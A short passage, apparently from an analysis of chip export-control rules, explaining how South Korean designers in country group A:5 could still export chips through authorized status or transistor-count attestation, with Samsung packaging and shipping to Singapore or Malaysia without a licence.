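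South Korean designers are in a better position, although none is on the approved list. Because South Korea is in A:5, they can still use either authorized status or the transistor counts. A Korean start-up that loses authorized status at the end of the year could have Samsung package its chip and attest to the transistor count. Samsung could then ship the chip to Singapore or Malaysia without a licence.
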